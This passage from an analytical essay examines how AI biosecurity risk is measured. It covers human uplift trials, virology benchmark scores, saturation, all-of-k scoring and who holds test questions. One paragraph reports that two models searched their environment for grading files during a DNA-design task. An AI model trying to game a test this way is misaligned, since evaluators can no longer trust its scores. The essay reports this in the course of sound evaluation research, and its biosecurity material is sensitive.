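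This threshold was better designed than the one for Opus 4. Anthropic required a significant difference between the groups and required at least some participants to succeed fully, so a large ratio between two poor scores would not have been enough.

The trial is also a rare direct check on whether people perform better with a model that has a higher benchmark score. Opus 4.6 scored about 8 points higher than Opus 4.5 on the creative biology questions, but people did not do significantly better with it. The trial had so few participants that a real improvement could have gone undetected, so the result shows only that an 8-point gain does not always lead to an obvious improvement in people's performance.

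In a separate trial, Anthropic tested whether models helped people write a detailed virology protocol. The groups with models made significantly fewer critical errors, but still too many to meet Anthropic's threshold.

Different time limits make these results hard to compare. Participants had two days for the planning trial, 20 hours for the creative biology trial and 90 minutes for each VCT question in Zhang and colleagues' study. Extra time might help people without a model catch up, or help those with one find its mistakes. The same problem affects comparisons between rounds of the virology protocol trial, because a group with more time can correct more errors even if its model is no better.

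Hindustan Times reports similar results from Anthropic's later tests of Claude Mythos. People with doctorates who used Anthropic's models worked much faster and wrote better protocols than those who had only the internet, but all the protocols contained critical errors. The models also tended to encourage unworkable ideas. In another test, an evaluator noted that Mythos had suggested steps "which would actually guarantee failure".

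These trials show that models can save trained biologists time and improve their written work. Because nobody carried out the protocols, the trials don't show whether the biologists would have fixed the errors once an experiment failed.

### Is tacit knowledge the main obstacle?

Sceptics argue that even a perfect score on a question set would be weak evidence of risk, because the main obstacles are physical. Ho and Berg describe the objections that written tests don't measure manual skill and that making a virus requires a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up without attracting attention.

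There are replies to both objections. Ho and Berg note that virologists consider manual skill important but don't seem to rank it far above other obstacles. Some tacit knowledge is also unwritten advice, which a model can supply. Many people already have access to a laboratory, legally or illegally. The experts Anthropic surveyed generally consider tacit knowledge important but also disagree about how much of a barrier it is.

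The laboratory trial partly supports each side. Few participants could measure liquids accurately at first, so on the second day the researchers lowered the standard for moving on to other tasks. YouTube was also popular, which suggests that novices needed to watch someone do the work. These findings fit the sceptics' view that a text conversation is a poor way to teach manual skill.

The importance of manual skill seems to vary between tasks. The researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices without a model succeeded. On the cloning task, participants with models often failed to get correct information about which materials to use. Better models could correct that kind of mistake without improving anyone's manual skill.

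The trial can't show whether laboratory access is a barrier for novices, because it gave everyone an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials. Ho and Berg had warned that such trials could overstate uplift for this reason. Such trials could also understate it, since a real attempt might last much longer and involve people with stronger motivation.

Trials with novices test the wrong group if the people to worry about already have a laboratory, because those people probably have some training too. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Hindustan Times that people with advanced degrees might gain more from models than novices do. One reason, according to Hong and colleagues, is that experts can ask more precise questions and reject bad suggestions.

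Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied Cold War weapons programmes, is more doubtful. She argues that people who need a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad. Her argument fits the novices in these trials well, but it is less convincing for a trained biologist working slightly outside their own field, who may know enough to test the advice.

Biological attacks are rare even though many people have the training to carry them out, which suggests that few trained people have a motive. According to Transformer, the deadliest biological attack in modern US history is still the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. The greater worry may therefore be untrained people who have a motive, but the laboratory trial found no significant uplift for novices.

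Luca Righetti, another senior researcher on the trial, warns against taking too much comfort from that result, because some novices did produce the harmless virus. Five of the nine people who completed the core sequence had no help from a model, so untrained people can sometimes succeed when someone else provides the laboratory and materials. Torres says researchers still lack good data on whether AI most helps experienced laboratory scientists or people especially skilled at using models.

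## How can a test be given more room?

An evaluator who can no longer tell strong models apart can write harder questions, score the old ones more strictly, set longer tasks, or combine several tests on one scale. Combining tests takes the least effort, but it adds no new information about the models.

### Harder questions

Donoughe points out in *When AI outgrows our best scientists* that a test with an expert-written answer key can no longer measure progress once models know more than the experts. World Class Bio, which SecureBio built to be much harder than the VCT, shows how soon that can happen. Its questions often depend on unpublished insights. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on World Class Bio and three other tests.

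| SecureBio test | Expert reference score | Pre-release GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | 22.1% | 52.0% |
| World Class Bio | 14% | 53.2% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33% | 56.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% | 64.7% |

Experts find World Class Bio harder than the VCT, but the model scored about the same on both. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2 Pro, had already reached 63.2% on the World Class Bio questions it answered. The formats differ, so the comparison is rough, but making a test harder for people clearly doesn't guarantee more room for models. (The VCT score also makes GPT-5.5 an unlikely source of the 61% that Hindustan Times reported, unless the test conditions were different.)

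Harder questions don't necessarily indicate greater risk either. Of the four tests, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers the most worrying material, and the model scored highest on it. Some knowledge is rare only because few people need it. A novice trying to make a known weapon would have little use for most of that knowledge, so World Class Bio is a poor measure of that danger. It is more relevant to Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which concerns models that replace scarce expertise. Question writers could ask reviewers to rate difficulty and relevance to misuse separately, which would show whether a model had improved on the questions most relevant to misuse.

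Large sets of realistic questions take a lot of expert work to build. OpenAI used 173 scientist contributors, 453 expert reviewers and 19,020 marking criteria for LifeSciBench, a test of everyday research tasks in the life sciences. The VCT had 68 contributors. LifeSciBench measures how useful a model is to scientists, so even a very high score would be weak evidence about misuse.

Donoughe suggests asking questions that no expert can answer but an experiment can, such as the result of a measurement nobody has made. The tasks Anthropic runs with Dyno Therapeutics use unpublished sequences, so a model can't have memorised the answers. On these tasks, one of Claude Opus 5's eight attempts was already better than the top human participant at predicting the properties of the best sequences.

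This approach shifts work from question writers to laboratories. It also has a ceiling, because measurements contain random error that even a perfect model couldn't predict. As Donoughe concedes, it doesn't work for new ideas, judgements or theories, whose value may take years to become clear. Anthropic cited weaknesses in similar areas when it placed Claude Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, so the method leaves out much of what developers most need to measure.

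### Counting only what a model gets right every time

A cheaper remedy is to ask each question several times and count it only if every answer is right. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) credits Yao and colleagues with introducing this measure, called pass^k, in a 2024 test of agents that use tools and deal with users. The familiar pass@k needs one success in k tries, while pass^k needs k successes. If a model has the same chance p of answering each question correctly, and its tries are independent,

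pass^k = p^k.

If a model gets credit for a question only when it answers correctly on all five tries, a model that is right 95% of the time scores 77%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 59%. The arithmetic is the same as for multiple-select questions with five statements.

But the wider gap doesn't make the models easier to tell apart. If both answer 322 questions five times, the plain average of each model's 1,610 answers separates them by about 5.4 standard errors, and the all-of-five score by about 5.1. When every question is equally hard for a model, the average already contains all the information in the answers about p.

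All-of-k scoring adds information when models differ in how consistently they fail. If all five tries must be correct, a model that always gets the same 80% of questions right still scores 80%, while a model with an 80% chance on every question drops to 33%. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a set of auditing tasks, shows how much real models differ in this respect.

| Model | Passed on one run | Passed on all eight runs |
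|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 31% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 18% |
| GLM-5.2 | 29% | 16% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% |

The gap between the top two grew from 3 points to 13, and GLM-5.2 pulled ahead of Kimi K3, which it had tied on single runs. But Grok 4.6 lost its whole 19-point lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the runs had been independent and the tasks equally hard, Opus 5.5 would have fallen to about 5% instead of 44%, so it mostly failed the same tasks each time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) found a similar change in rankings when models attempted 507 business tasks 20 times each. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts but second when models had to pass all 20 attempts at a task.

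The extra spread in scores may not appear where evaluators need it. In *CausalDS* (2026), a test of causal reasoning in data analysis, models' scores differed more under all-of-three scoring than under any-of-three scoring, but mostly among the weaker open models.

No virology test appears to have published all-of-k results, but SecureBio's margin of error allows a rough estimate. SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's VCT score as 52.0% ± 0.3%, from at least ten runs. If that margin is the standard error over ten runs, or 3,220 answers, the average of p(1 − p) across the questions is about 0.003² × 3,220, or 0.03, where p is the model's chance of answering a given question correctly. Since p² = p − p(1 − p), the model would answer about 0.52 − 0.03, or 49%, of the questions correctly twice in a row. It seems to have got nearly the same questions right every time, so requiring repeated correct answers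 would create little extra room.

Free-text answers probably vary more than selections from a list. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) collected ten answers to each of 60 medical cases and counted only the worst answer to each. A specialised medical model lost about a third of its score, and Gemini-2.5 and Qwen3-235B lost two-thirds. Those models are old, but the result suggests that all-of-k scoring would add more room to long-form tasks than to the VCT.

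The one biological case uses a task from *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a suite of biology tasks for agents. Reflection AI ran the suite's ten-item DNA-design task three times on each of 13 open-weight models. Beam passed 82% of its completed tries and solved every item at least once. Its five failures must have fallen on three to five different items, so it passed every completed try on only five to seven of the ten. Requiring a pass on every completed try would give Beam room to improve, but it could not separate the three leading models, which never failed.

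Reliability matters most to a user who can't check the answers. A model's average score suggests how often a single answer will be right, but a user who asks five times may take agreement as a sign that the answers are correct, which is dangerous if the model keeps making the same mistake. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test on patient records, therefore reports how often all of a model's verdicts agree, and how often they agree on the wrong one. On a virology test, questions that repeatedly get the same "wrong" answer would also be worth checking for errors in the answer key.

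SecureBio already runs its tests ten times or more, so it could publish all-of-k scores without any new runs. There would be no human scores to compare them with, though, because the virologists answered each question only once and would remember it the second time. All-of-k scoring is also the wrong choice for ruling out a capability, since it makes every model look weaker. If the marker is unreliable, it also lowers the ceiling, as happens with tasks that have many subtasks.

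### Longer tasks with tools

Models that score about the same on a short task can differ on a longer one. In Anthropic's RNA design task, Claude Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, or slightly better, when each had two hours of tool use. Anthropic also gave the models eight graded reports from earlier attempts and 24 hours to improve on them. Opus 5 then scored slightly below Mythos 5 on every measure but one. The differences were small and each model had few attempts, but the results fit Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5 is better at long scientific work.

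Length alone doesn't keep a test difficult. Biologists with doctorates averaged 24% on ABC-Bench, according to Ben Mueller of SecureBio in Donoughe's post, and leading models matched or beat them. Liu and colleagues published the benchmark in June 2026, and three open-weight models had perfect scores on its DNA-design task that year. ABC-Bench still has an advantage over a question set because people can try out some of its answers. In one check, a laboratory robot successfully carried out a protocol that a model had written.

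The main drawback of longer tasks is that a test can include fewer of them. Zhang and colleagues allowed novices 90 minutes for each VCT question, 5 hours for each of three ABC-Bench tasks, and 13 hours for a long-form virology task. In those 13 hours, a participant could attempt eight or nine VCT questions. Scores based on fewer items have larger errors. On a ten-item test, each item is worth 10 points, and a model with a true score of 80% will often score 70% or 90%.

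Marking the steps of a workflow separately shows where a model fails, which a single pass or fail would hide. SecureBio's ABLE does this with one planning task and eight tasks in which the agent carries out steps using specialised biological AI models. But SecureBio has expert scores for only three of the nine tasks. The pre-release GPT-5.5 also refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions about its ability.

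Tools also give a model new ways to earn marks without doing the work. While reviewing runs of the DNA-design task, Reflection AI found that Inkling 1T and Beam had searched their working environment for files about the grading. The two models found nothing useful, and GLM-5.2 got a perfect score without searching for any such files. Evaluators of long tasks still have to read what the model did as well as mark what it submitted, which adds to the work of grading.

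### Putting several tests on one scale

Evaluators can also combine the tests they already have. SecureBio publishes a Bio Capabilities Index that uses the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI progress from Epoch AI. The method applies the idea behind item response theory to whole tests instead of single questions. The expected score of model m on test b is

1/(1 + exp(−a_b(C_m − D_b))),

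where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the test's difficulty, and a_b sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the published scores. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so Epoch AI has to choose where the scale starts and how large its units are.

Results from models that have taken more than one test make it possible to place the tests on a common scale. Suppose a shared model scores 88% on an easy test and 50% on a hard one, and a = 1 for both. The hard test is then 2 units more difficult. An old model that scores 50% on the easy test is 2 units below the shared model, and a new model that scores 73% on the hard test is 1 unit above it. The new model is therefore 3 units more capable than the old one, although they never took the same test.

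This would be a good way to link scores on the original VCT to scores on VCT-V2. Several models would have to take both versions, because errors in a single shared model's scores would affect every comparison that relies on it. In the example, with 100 questions per test, the link would have a standard error of nearly 0.4 units.

The index can't show a difference between models that none of its tests detects, including differences in skills the tests leave out. If two models answer everything correctly on every test, their scores show only that both are above a certain level. The fit may still give each a number, but that number would come from the method's assumptions. Faulty answer keys add another error, because the formula assumes that a capable enough model can reach 100%.

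A single number can also mislead when models have different strengths. Kimi K3 clearly beat Beam on molecular biology but not on the two virology tests. An index that averaged these results would put Kimi K3 ahead, and a reader might wrongly conclude that it was the more worrying model in virology.

### What 60 benchmarks show about design

Akhtar and colleagues compared 60 text-only benchmarks to find out which features protect against saturation. Of those less than two years old, 42.9% had saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when they analysed all the features together. After they adjusted for age, the number of citations no longer had a significant effect.

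Size was the other consistent predictor, and larger tests were less saturated. This is partly because the saturation index is calculated using the number of questions. If the best and fifth-best models score 61% and 55%, the default index is 0.93 on a test of 100 questions and 0.48 on a test of 10,000. More questions make it easier to tell models apart, but the finding doesn't show that models take longer to master a large test.

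Benchmarks put together by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. This is encouraging for virology tests, but Akhtar and colleagues concede that age is still a confounder, since the crowdsourced benchmarks in their sample were older on average. Age also complicates the comparison between benchmarks with documented faults and those without. The faulty ones were more saturated, but they were 51.5 months old on average, against 30.9 months for the rest, so people may have had more time to find their faults.

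Keeping test data private made no measurable difference to saturation, and Akhtar and colleagues advise against relying on secrecy alone. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four had saturated, the true saturation rate for private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. There are also safety reasons to keep virology tests private.

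The result on answer format is more reliable because the two groups were of similar age. The 28 benchmarks with fixed answer options had saturated about as much as the 31 with open answers. This seems to conflict with the results on ProtocolQA, where models scored much lower after OpenAI removed the options. Both results can be true if open answers make a test harder at first but don't stop models from improving on it. Removing the options may therefore give an evaluator a year or two before they need a better test.

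### When to retire a test

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers decide in advance when they will revise or retire a test. Otherwise a developer could drop a test just as its results became inconvenient. A reasonable rule would be to stop using a test to compare strong models once a question-by-question analysis can't separate them and a review of the answer key shows that they are close to the ceiling. A test whose scores have only stagnated is worth repairing, because a larger or better-marked version might still separate the models.

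A saturated test can remain useful for other purposes. A small model that fails easy virology questions, despite good prompting and no refusals, is unlikely to be much help with harder work, and a multiple-choice test can show this in minutes. Unlearning research also still needs such tests. But fewer and fewer models score low enough to be ruled out this way, now that even open-weight models outscore the experts on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test.

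Evaluators of strong models need evidence that doesn't depend on an answer key. Three SecureBio scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours questioning pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. One version proposed experiments that largely matched those in an unpublished study, which no benchmark could have shown. It also misread a paper and defended its reading until an expert pointed out the mistake. Refusals kept two of the experts from finding the limits of the model's knowledge in their own fields, so this kind of questioning works best with a helpful-only model.

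Trials with people can also run out of room at the bottom of the scale. Reflection AI gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to plan a high-risk virology project, ten of them with Beam and ten with Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi K3 average would have been about 1.1.

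Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial can't support that conclusion because it had no group with only internet access. Almost everyone also scored zero, so the trial can't show whether one model helps more than the other. An easier task, or credit for smaller steps, would have been more informative.

### Who should hold the questions, and what should they publish?

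Developers can run the VCT themselves, but SecureBio keeps ABLE for independent assessments. A developer with its own copy can test every snapshot of a model, including helpful-only versions. It can also tune its models to the test, perhaps without meaning to. Keeping the test with outside evaluators avoids that problem, but they get much less access to each model. For example, SecureBio had access to the pre-release GPT-5.5 for about a week.

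Dividing the questions would give some of the benefits of both. The developer would hold one part for routine testing, and an outside body would keep the rest and change some of its questions regularly. Comparing a model's scores on the two parts would also help detect leaks, as with Humanity's Last Exam. The scores would be less precise, however, because splitting 322 questions in half raises the standard error of a score near 50% from 2.8 points to 3.9. A government institute would be well suited to hold the outside part, since it doesn't rely on developers for income.

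Whoever holds the questions should publish two error bars, one showing how much a score might change if the model were asked the same questions again and one showing how much it might change with a new set of equally hard questions. The second matters more for a claim about a model's knowledge of virology. SecureBio's ± 0.3 points for GPT-5.5 on the VCT appears to be the first kind, since it is too small to include the uncertainty from having only 322 questions, which is about 2.8 points. For comparing two models, evaluators should also publish how many questions each got right that the other got wrong.

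The results of an answer-key review can be published even if the questions are kept private. The test's holder could report how many questions outside experts checked, how many answers they disputed, and the score ceiling this implies. For the VCT, publishing these numbers would reveal nothing about any virus.
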